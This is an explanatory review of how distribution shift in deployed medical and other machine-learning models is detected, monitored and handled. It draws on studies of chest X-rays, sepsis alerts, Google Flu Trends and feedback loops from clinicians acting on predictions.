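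An average over 14 conditions can also hide a drop in performance on one of them. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, but F1 scores for individual conditions changed more. A hospital that has labels should therefore track each condition separately.

In other experiments, the researchers increased the share of one patient group and compared 4,000 images from the altered sample with 4,000 reference images. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. The test was also better at detecting an increase in inpatients, who made up 57% of patients, than in outpatients, who made up 19%. This does not fit the researchers' initial suspicion that increases in rare groups are easier to detect.

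Detecting the shift depended heavily on sample size. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, however much the researchers increased the share of men. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

Another difficulty, according to *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, is that hospitals often don't record the characteristic that defines an important group. For example, developers might validate an eye-screening model on images from many kinds of camera, but clinics might use it mostly with low-quality cameras. Counting patients by age and sex would not reveal this.

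Detecting a change is also not enough to choose a remedy. A new scanner or a software update can alter the look of every image, and some methods automatically correct a model for that. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that these corrections fail if the disease has become more or less common. For example, a correction that adjusted the scores until the model flagged as many patients as before would hide a real outbreak. The paper presents a method that sorts detected shifts into changes in prevalence, covariate shifts and mixtures of the two. The method combines the classifier's outputs with image features that another network learned without diagnostic labels.

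### Aerial photographs

Drones face a similar problem when they fly over unfamiliar places. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, using only scene types the collections shared. The smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% on one collection and from 98% to 84% on the other. The change that caused these losses combined differences in geography, cameras and much else.

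The detectors compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 new photographs with the reference data, and larger windows generally had higher detection rates. On the collection with the larger loss, the Cramér–von Mises test, which uses all the gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of only the largest, had a high detection rate even with 16 photographs. A detector based on the Hellinger distance needed more photographs to do so. However, the study calculated these rates only from windows that contained the new photographs. A detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%, so the rates can't show which detector is best.

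Other detectors judge one photograph at a time. The six tested took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per photograph, but they were much less reliable, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. At a setting that caught 95% of the new photographs, they would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs about a minute to fill a window of 64 photographs, which is fast enough for a survey but too slow for avoiding obstacles.

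### Alarms about harmless changes

The main objection to monitoring inputs is that changes in them are often only weakly related to a loss of accuracy. Badea and colleagues tested this with changes designed to be harmless. In the classifiers they used, the last layer calculates each output score as a weighted sum of 1,024 internal features, and many changes to the features leave every sum the same. For example, if a score is the sum of two features, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other does not change the score.

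The researchers made changes of this kind, in three sizes, to the features of two chest X-ray classifiers. The predictions stayed the same in all six cases, but a test on condensed features raised an alarm each time. A test on the five output scores raised no alarms. A hospital that monitored only the features would have investigated six changes that could not have affected patients.

They then altered the X-ray images in 30 ways, such as by blurring, rotating or brightening them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. To see which signals predicted harm, the researchers compared them with the rise in the Brier score. The change in the average predicted probability predicted harm best. The feature-based signals did no better than assuming that every alteration did the average amount of harm.

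Hospitals still have reason to monitor features as well as outputs. When the researchers measured harm by the loss of AUROC or F1 instead of the Brier score, an MMD signal based on features performed best. The Brier score depends directly on the predicted probabilities, so it's not surprising that a change in their average predicts it well. Neither classifier reached the researchers' minimum AUROC of 0.75, and edited images are a rough substitute for a new scanner. The harmless changes provide stronger evidence, because it follows mathematically that they leave the predictions unchanged.

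### Replaying a shift on labelled data

If the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm, a monitor has to estimate the harm itself. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this without current labels. Their method reproduces the observed change in older, labeled data, runs the model on the altered data, and measures how much its performance drops.

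The right way to reproduce a change depends on its source. The researchers give the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening has dropped. Subscribers may be losing interest, in which case more of them will leave, or a database fault may have replaced some listening records with zeros, in which case subscribers are as loyal as before.

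Two existing methods each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, which suits a real change in the subscribers. Optimal transport matches new cases to old ones and carries over the old labels, which suits a fault in the records. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
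|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the listening records become zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption is true. When both changes happen together, both methods are worse than assuming that nothing has happened.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately. If a fault has removed the ages of 60% of current subscribers, they delete ages from the old data at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then reweight the old cases to match the current subscribers on inputs the fault did not affect.

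In tests on the streaming data with missing values, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 5 for importance weighting and 13 for assuming no change. Across 12 public datasets, the average errors were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4 points, respectively. For a model of loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score. The researchers also introduced the faults themselves and gave the method information about them, whereas in practice someone would have to find the faults first.

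The method can also estimate how much a repair would help. In a 12-week replay of the streaming data with five faults, a failed link to subscriber profiles affected many cases in the sixth week, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a change in how the system classified payments would have helped more. A drift detector alone could not have shown which fault to repair first.

In the eighth week of the same replay, the model's performance dropped sharply and the estimate did not show it. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The method's main limit is that it assumes subscribers who look the same on the inputs used for the weighting are as likely to leave as before, so it can't detect a change in that likelihood. It makes unlabelled data more informative, but someone still has to check some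 real outcomes.

### Updates triggered by an alarm

Subasri and colleagues replayed the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a neural network on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's predictions. This combination had done best in tests where they added noise and swapped inputs.

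The detector found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered D-dimer, a test for blood clots, and BNP, a test for heart failure. With these shifts, the model performed worse for several groups of patients, and its AUROC fell by 0.12 among those with respiratory disease. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests, perhaps because the model hardly relied on troponin or the change was too small to detect. It also found no shift when the researchers pooled the data from the Covid-19 pandemic, but it found one in April 2020 when they used the 14-day window.

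An alarm from this detector could mean that a model performed worse for some patients but better for others. When the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over but rose by 0.07 for younger ones.

The researchers then simulated updates between March 2019 and August 2020. Updates triggered by the detector worked better than updates at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The best settings were a p-value threshold of 0.01, tests on 1,000 hospital stays, and training data from the previous 60 days. Longer training made the model lose older patterns and fit the recent data too closely.

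The size of the benefit is uncertain. Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, at best barely better than chance. The losses elsewhere in the paper are much smaller, so the figure may be an error. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings based on results from the same 18 months, which would make the benefit look larger than a hospital could expect from settings fixed in advance.

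Updating the model requires labels, even though the detector works without them. A hospital with recent outcomes for retraining can first use them to measure the model's accuracy, and skip the update if the model is still accurate enough.

### A trial of FAMOS

Luis and colleagues ran FAMOS on stored X-rays at two large National Health Service (NHS) organisations in Britain. The system is federated, meaning each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. Some of the researchers worked for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform. The researchers wanted to find out whether such monitoring is practical, so they did not introduce a known change or measure the programs' accuracy.

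The system processed 898 images at one site and 564 at the other, and results reached the dashboard in an average of 20 seconds. At the first site, it flagged 78 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. This count is a poor measure of drift because the researchers had set the threshold to flag roughly the most unusual tenth of images. At the second site, they extracted the data after the platform's 30-day storage period had ended, so they could not analyse the inputs or predictions. A hospital that wants to investigate slow changes has to keep its records for longer.

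The CUSUM charts raised four alarms, three about one program and one about the other. One of the alarms was for a rise in reports of masses in the middle of the chest. All four may have been false. Each abnormality has two charts, and each chart has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a system that monitored 40 abnormalities would produce about four false alarms without any drift. The charts also adjusted only for age and sex, so a run of very ill inpatients could have triggered an alarm.

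FAMOS also tracked how often doctors and radiographers accepted the programs' results. At the second site, the fitted acceptance rate rose from 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The readers may have come to rely on the results too much, or learned when to trust them. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which without a correct diagnosis for each image. The site also had only four readers, so one person's habits could account for much of the trend.

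### How AEGIS decides on a retrained model

AEGIS, developed at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, adds rules for deciding what to do with a retrained model. It is meant to help manufacturers document changes that regulators have approved in advance. In each round, it adds a new batch of data to the training set, retrains the model, and tests it on a fixed set of patients. It then applies the first of the following rules that fits. The thresholds come from a sepsis experiment, and Afdideh and colleagues call them illustrative.

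| Result | Decision on the new model |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first model's | Clinical review |
| Moderate drift (a score from 0.30 to 0.70) | Conditional approval |
| None of these | Approve |

A separate alarm monitors the model already in use, which is sensible because a hospital can have a bad new model and a failing old one at the same time.

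The researchers tested the rules on intensive care records from two hospitals. In the later rounds, they introduced most of the changes themselves. The drift score appears to be the share of the 34 inputs that fail a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, since one reported score, 0.412, equals 14/34 to three decimal places.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
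| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.72–0.75 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.922 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean batch, but training data contaminated from the second hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.922 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 0.920 | 1 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.919 | 0.029 | Approve |
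| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted inputs and labels | 0.428 | 0.999 | 0.912 | 1 | Reject, with alarm |

Because the researchers designed these changes to trigger particular decisions, the results show that the software follows its rules, as they acknowledge, but not that the rules are good. In round 8, AEGIS approved a model with a sensitivity of 0.697, although it had sent one with 0.702 to clinical review in round 7. The paper indicates that the comparison with the first model would have sent the round 8 model to review too, but that AEGIS defers this check in such a case. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk to the old model strengthens the case for releasing the new one. That is true only if the new model handles the changed data better, which a test on the fixed set can't show.

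The difference of 0.021 that led to the review in round 7 is also small, about seven patients if 8% of the 4,067 patients in the fixed set had sepsis.

A separate experiment tested the drift score on real differences between the two hospitals. The researchers drew 100 batches from each hospital and compared them with reference patients from the first hospital.

| Patients per batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Second-hospital batches that reached 0.30 | False alarms |
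|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

With 100 patients, the score separated the hospitals perfectly, but the alarm never went off. The average score was 0.153 for the second hospital and 0.001 for the first, so a lower threshold would have detected the change with a fifth of the patients. None of the 100 batches from the first hospital caused a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, and it could be higher over several years than in samples from one period. The experiment also doesn't show whether the difference between the hospitals harmed the model.

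In the second application, which outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, the fixed test set caused a different problem. The researchers scored each model by the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline and is 1 for a perfect match. For this model, AEGIS rejected any update that scored lower on the fixed set than the last approved version. Between rounds 7 and 11, the score on the fixed set fell from 0.742 to 0.707, so AEGIS rejected every update after round 7. Yet the score on newly arriving scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931.

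If future patients' scans resemble the new ones, these rejections may have kept a worse model in use. But the later scans may have been easier, and only testing the approved model on the same scans could settle this. A fixed test set helps catch damage from a bad update, but it gradually becomes less representative of current patients. If doctors redefine the disease, a correctly updated model will also score worse on it.

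### Recalibrating, retraining or leaving the model alone

Recalibration needs much less data than retraining. In an earlier example, sepsis became twice as common, and adding 0.81 to the model's log-odds restored its probabilities. A hospital could estimate that one number to within roughly 0.25 from 500 recent patients, 100 of them with sepsis. If it used the same patients to refit a model with 91 inputs, as many as the Toronto model has, it would have only about one sepsis case per input.

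The AEGIS results suggest that changing the alert threshold can correct some losses of performance. The AUROC stayed between 0.912 and 0.924 in every round of the sepsis experiment, while sensitivity ranged from 0.428 to 0.824. Even after training on corrupted data, the model ranked patients almost as well as before, but it scored too few of them above the alert threshold. A lower threshold could have recovered most of the lost sensitivity. The model that went to clinical review had lost some sensitivity but gained specificity, so it too may have needed only a different threshold.

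Retraining is necessary when the ranking has deteriorated, for example because doctors now define the disease differently. Retraining takes more data, and the new model can be worse than the old one. In the brain tumour experiment, a model trained on 200 scans had a Dice coefficient of 0.646. It took 1,000 scans to reach 0.725, about the same as the reference model's 0.726. A hospital that discards its old data and retrains on a few recent weeks of data risks a similar loss.

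Adding data from other sites does not always improve a model. In the Toronto study, adding data from community hospitals made the model worse at academic ones. Refitting only the network's last layer on local data, a compromise between recalibration and full retraining, improved results at six of the seven hospitals.

Leaving the model alone can also be the best choice. Over the first five updates of the AEGIS sepsis experiment, the training set doubled to 16,268 patients, but the AUROC rose only from 0.922 to 0.924. A temporary change, such as a wave of infection, may end before the hospital has collected enough outcomes to retrain the model. If the change comes from a faulty data feed, staff should repair the feed rather than retrain the model.

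*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends combining preventive and pre-emptive maintenance with responses to problems that have already appeared. None of the replays compared recalibration with retraining on the same patients, so they can't show how often recalibration alone is enough. A hospital could find out by running the old model, a recalibrated copy and a retrained one in the background for a few months. It would have to score all three on patients who arrived after the update, because the retrained model would have an unfair advantage on cases it was trained on.

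## Records of systems in daily use

Records of a system in daily use reflect how people act on the model's output, which archive tests and replays leave out. They also reflect the late blood results and software changes that occur in an ordinary year. But nobody controls what changes or when, so it is harder to establish why accuracy fell.

### Four unchanged systems over two years

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. He anonymised the systems and left out any that their owners had retrained or given new alert thresholds, so the models stayed the same throughout.

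| System | What it predicts | Where staff use it | Predictions | Label delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | Hospital wards | 1,240,000 | 1–3 days |
| B | Sepsis within 6–12 hours | Emergency department and wards | 410,000 | 3–14 days |
| C | A diagnosis | Specialist outpatient clinics | 96,000 | 2–8 weeks |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | Radiology | 68,000 | 7–30 days |

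Kopanitsa compared each system's validation results from before launch with its results in the first six months of use and afterwards. The arrows in the table follow that order.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
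| C | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
| D | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

In the first six months, System A's AUROC fell by 0.01, which could easily be chance. Its calibration slope fell by 0.13, about 3.5 times the standard error implied by the published confidence intervals. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the change in calibration.

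Later, System A's predictions were much too extreme. If its slope and intercept come from a single fitted equation, patients with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 8%, those with a predicted risk of 70% had a real risk of about 56%, and a prediction of 20% was still roughly right. Ward staff who took the predictions literally would have worried too much about the patients with the highest predicted risk and too little about those with the lowest.

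The decline was gradual, and it doesn't depend on where Kopanitsa divided early from later use. With a first phase of three, six or nine months, the slope fell from validation by an average of 0.08, 0.11 or 0.14 respectively, and the AUROC by an average of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03.

### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa then looked for measurements that varied with the calibration slope. Some described the data feed, such as the share of expected inputs missing when the model ran and how late the data arrived, and others described the patients. The table gives standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of −0.42 means that when a measurement was one standard deviation higher, the slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower.

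| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in outcome prevalence | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The demographic coefficients are all compatible with zero. The pattern also held when Kopanitsa pooled the systems and left out one at a time. In these pooled analyses, the operational indicators, including missing and late inputs, explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation, and the population indicators 5% to 7%.

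In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, blood results the laboratory hadn't finished, and notes staff hadn't completed. Suppose a patient's pulse was 130 at two in the morning and treatment has since brought it down to 95, but nobody has entered the new reading. At eight o'clock the model still uses 130 and gives it as much weight as a fresh measurement. Extreme readings tend to move back towards normal, so a model that relies on old ones makes predictions that are too extreme, which lowers the calibration slope.

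The effect of a missing value depends on how the system fills it in. If it replaces a pending blood result with a normal one, it will underestimate the risk for patients whose doctors were worried enough to order the test.

A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, but for System C it must wait two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Kopanitsa reports that missing and late inputs increased before calibration got worse or at the same time. Even if both happened at the same time, the hospital would learn of a problem with System C weeks earlier from the inputs than from the diagnoses. This advantage is smallest for System A, which has the largest coefficient for missing inputs, because its outcomes arrive within three days.

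Kopanitsa proposes that hospitals use these operational signals to start an investigation, then use outcomes to confirm what they find. His framework also lists recalibration among the steps to take before that confirmation. Hospitals can repair a slow data feed at that stage, but recalibration is hard because it requires outcomes.

### Doubts about the four systems

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently got worse before discrimination (the ability to rank patients, measured by the AUROC), but this is well supported only for Systems A and B. System D doesn't fit the pattern. Its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months, slightly more than chance would readily explain. Its calibration slope fell from 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.09) to 0.95 (0.88 to 1.02), a change within the margin of uncertainty. The calibration intercept changed a little more clearly,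 so calibration and discrimination probably began to worsen at about the same time.

The associations are also weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same two years will be correlated. Missing inputs rose as calibration worsened, but the age of the hospital's computers would also have been correlated with calibration. Kopanitsa's analysis of all the systems together includes a term for time, which removes a straight-line trend but not a curved one. He also compared each month's missing inputs with calibration one and two months later, but steady trends would produce a correlation there too. Each system supplied at most 24 monthly values, which is not much data for separating the effects of several indicators.

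Demographics played a small role, possibly because the patients changed little. The outcome rate in System A, for example, stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. A hospital that merged with another or faced an epidemic could get a very different result. Kopanitsa cautions that his findings do not mean population change is irrelevant.

Some of the early loss may come from differences between archived and live data rather than from drift. Validation data usually come from an archive, where every blood result has had time to arrive. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on software for running models inside a hospital's records system, describes silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data than on archived data, probably in part because some inputs in the archive weren't available when the live models ran. Such a gap would be present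 from the first day, so it could explain part of System A's initial fall in slope but not the further fall from 0.88 to 0.71.

The study has one author and covers one organisation, and outsiders cannot access the data. Kopanitsa attributes the missing inputs to changes in working practices but describes no particular change, such as a new form or a new link to the laboratory. Because the systems are anonymous, nobody else can ask the staff what changed.

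### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

The Epic sepsis alert at the University of Michigan is a better documented and much faster case. The hospital paused the alert in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient.

Nurses noticed the problem first. Karandeep Singh, head of the clinical AI committee at the university's health system, said they had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable"; Piatek quotes him in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the health system. The committee could raise the threshold or stop the alerts, but it couldn't refit the model to the new patients because version 1, as Dutta and colleagues note, had fixed coefficients.

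Singh and others later checked whether the number of alerts had really risen. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) used scores from Michigan and three other health systems, in New York, Boston and St Louis. It applied Michigan's threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first Covid-19 case.

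| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts, because people who come in for planned operations are seldom very ill. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 ÷ 6,634). Cancellations also can't explain the 410 additional alerts a day, which must have come from patients who were sicker than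 usual or had illnesses that the model misclassified as sepsis.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls Michigan's alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure their accuracy. They point out that more than a quarter of the people admitted with Covid-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Many of the alerts may therefore have correctly flagged patients in danger. They could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. Pausing the alert was reasonable in either case, since the nurses couldn't keep up with it. Nobody seems to have measured how many cases of bacterial sepsis staff recognised later because the alert was paused.

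Tracking the share of patients with an alert would have revealed the change early. That share stayed at 9% or 10% in the two months before the first case, then reached 11% in the week after it and 15% a week later, before Michigan acted. The number of alerts was a slower signal, because the fall in patients at first hid the rise in the rate. The change would also have been harder to see at a single hospital than across all 24. At a hospital with about 420 patients, the average, the daily share varies by one or two percentage points through chance alone, so staff might have missed a rise to 11% but should have noticed 15%. Alert rates rose at most of the larger hospitals, while the changes varied more among smaller ones.

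The letter recommends the kind of response that Michigan made. It says that doctors and nurses should report when a model's output conflicts with their judgement, and that the committee should make reporting easy and tell them what it did about the problem. The committee's chair co-wrote the letter, so this advice and the episode are not independent evidence for each other.

### Google Flu Trends

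Google Flu Trends used the frequency of certain searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. It was meant to fill the gap left by official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically arrived about two weeks late.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) traces part of the trouble to how Google built the model. Its developers chose, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance, or only because people search for them in winter. The developers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. The first version missed the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which came outside the usual season, and Google updated the model that year.

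The updated version erred in the opposite direction, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the estimates were more than double the official figures.

The usual explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it can't explain errors that began in 2011, and the model had withstood earlier scares. They think changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause. In June 2011, Google said it had begun to suggest additional search terms. In February 2012, it said it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold could now be led to search for flu. This was a concept shift, because the same amount of illness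 produced more flu searches, and the model should therefore have given a lower estimate for the same number of searches.

The researchers found that searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Google never published the 45 search terms it used, so outsiders couldn't check which had become more common, or when.

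Outsiders could find the error in Google Flu Trends only because the CDC publishes its own figures. Lazer and colleagues compared the service with a simple projection from CDC data that were already a few weeks old. Google's average error was 56% larger than the projection's. A model that combined both sources and corrected for recent errors cut Google's error by about half. The correction worked because one week's error predicted the next week's well.

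Google Flu Trends had been overestimating flu levels for almost 18 months when *Nature* drew attention to the errors, even though free, reliable labels were available after about two weeks. A simple rule, such as investigating after eight consecutive weeks of overestimates, would probably have raised an alarm in 2011. Google announced changes to the model in October 2013.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

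Google's engineers changed the data behind the flu model while they were improving something else. A clinical model can change its own data when doctors act on its warnings, as in the earlier example where they prevented half of the kidney injuries a model had warned of. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 review, points out that such a model will appear to overestimate risk.

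In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without an alert. A model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 80 of these 100 and 90 of the other 900. Doctors treat all 170 flagged patients, none of whom they would otherwise have treated, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
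| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 90% | 86% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 98% | 98% |

The model is as good as it was at launch, and 40 people are better off, but three of the four measures have fallen. The fourth, negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who stay well), is unchanged because the alerts did not affect those patients' care.

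*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026, preprint) simulated this effect. In one set of simulations, the model's true performance stayed the same while its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was then about 40% below its true value, and measured positive predictive value was about 65% below.

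Part of the decline Kopanitsa measured may reflect a benefit to patients. If staff prevent events among the patients with the highest scores, those scores will look too high, which lowers both the calibration slope and the intercept. Both fell most in Systems A and B, which gave ward teams a list of patients to review or sent them alerts. The steady outcome rate in System A suggests that this effect was small, since in the example above the rate drops from 10% to 6%. But Kopanitsa did not model the effect, so its size is unknown.

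Stable accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a model predicts which patients will die despite an operation, and surgeons stop operating on those patients. If some of them would have survived with the operation, the model has done harm, yet their deaths count as correct predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows when this happens and finds that a fall in discrimination after a model's release can mean the model is helping.

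### Ways to recover the true accuracy

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for a random sample of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a model, withholding its alerts may put patients at risk. The example allows a rough estimate of the harm. If the hospital withholds alerts for one patient in ten, about 10 of every 1,000 patients will both be in the sample and deteriorate. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the hospital needs about 137 such cases, or 13,700 patients overall, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. At the original sensitivity, about 55 of those 137 people would have avoided the event if the hospital had shown the alert. Few ethics committees would accept that for a serious outcome, although it might be tolerable for a mild one.

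Hospitals could instead track patients' outcomes, such as ward death rates. Ansari and colleagues point out that an accurate model may not improve outcomes if clinicians ignore it or have no effective treatment, and that outcomes also change with the seasons. Another suggestion is to include treatment among the model's inputs, but the model may then associate treatment with high risk, because doctors mostly treat the sickest patients.

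Ansari and colleagues propose a correction instead. Let C be the change in the event rate that the model causes, which is negative if the model helps. Then

true positive predictive value = measured value − C ÷ share of patients flagged

true sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients who are unflagged and have the event) ÷ (measured event rate − C).

To estimate C, the analyst needs to know how many more patients receive treatment because of the model and how much the treatment lowers their risk. In the example, 17% of patients receive additional treatment, which lowers their average risk by 23.5 percentage points, so C = −0.17 × 0.235 = −0.04. The true positive predictive value is then 0.235 + 0.04 ÷ 0.17 = 0.47, and the true sensitivity is 1 − 0.02 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.80, both of which are correct.

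The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the analyst thought that treatment lowered risk by 12 points instead of 23.5, the corrected figures would be 36% and 75%, and the model would still seem to have become worse. Estimating the effect from ordinary records requires data on everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that every such influence has been included. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it cannot be used for the Epic model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes. So far the evidence for the method comes from simulations, in which the researchers knew the true answer.

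Ansari and colleagues also discuss earlier work that adapted cumulative-sum charts to this problem. Its simulations suggest that the charts become less effective as clinicians trust the model more, which is when the bias is greatest. Kopanitsa's operational signals partly avoid the problem, because a missing blood result is visible before anyone acts on the prediction. But these signals measure the state of the data feed rather than the model's accuracy.

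### Retraining on altered records

A hospital that trusts its records and updates the model with them may do more harm. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such an update can remove useful signals. In the example, the updated model would estimate the risk for patients like the 170 at 24%, not 47%. If the alert threshold were 30%, most of them would no longer trigger an alert. Doctors would stop treating them, and the 40 events that treatment had prevented would occur.

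Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of emergency admission to hospital. When its designers built the fourth version, general practitioners could already see the third version's scores and might act on them to keep patients out of hospital. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, the paper on the fourth version, lists this as a practical problem with replacing a score that is already in use.

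A model's mistakes can also enter the labels used to train and test its successor. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review, describes a laboratory system, reported by Day and colleagues, that had influenced how staff classified samples. Those classifications then became training data for the next model. If the old model misclassified five samples and staff accepted four of its errors, a new model that repeated all five would be marked wrong only once, while one that classified all five correctly would be marked wrong four times. The review suggests testing new versions on separate data that people have classified independently.

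### Reports from monitoring programmes

The Mayo Clinic's kidney stone laboratory ran one of the few routine checks with published numbers, probably on the same system in which Day and colleagues later found the label problem. Laboratory staff identify what a stone is made of from its infrared spectrum. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Analyzing Kidney Stone Composition*, a commentary, describes how the laboratory ran a model alongside them for a year. Twice a week, a report listed the stones on which the model and the technologist disagreed, and another technologist decided which result was right. Over the year's 81,517 spectra, the laboratory revised results at nearly eight times the previous year's rate, because the comparison exposed human errors that would otherwise have gone out to doctors.

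The same report could also be used to detect drift, since a sudden rise in disagreements between the model and the technologists would need explaining, whether the cause was the model, the instrument or a new member of staff. It would not show cases in which the model and the technologist made the same mistake, which are more likely if technologists see the model's answer before giving their own.

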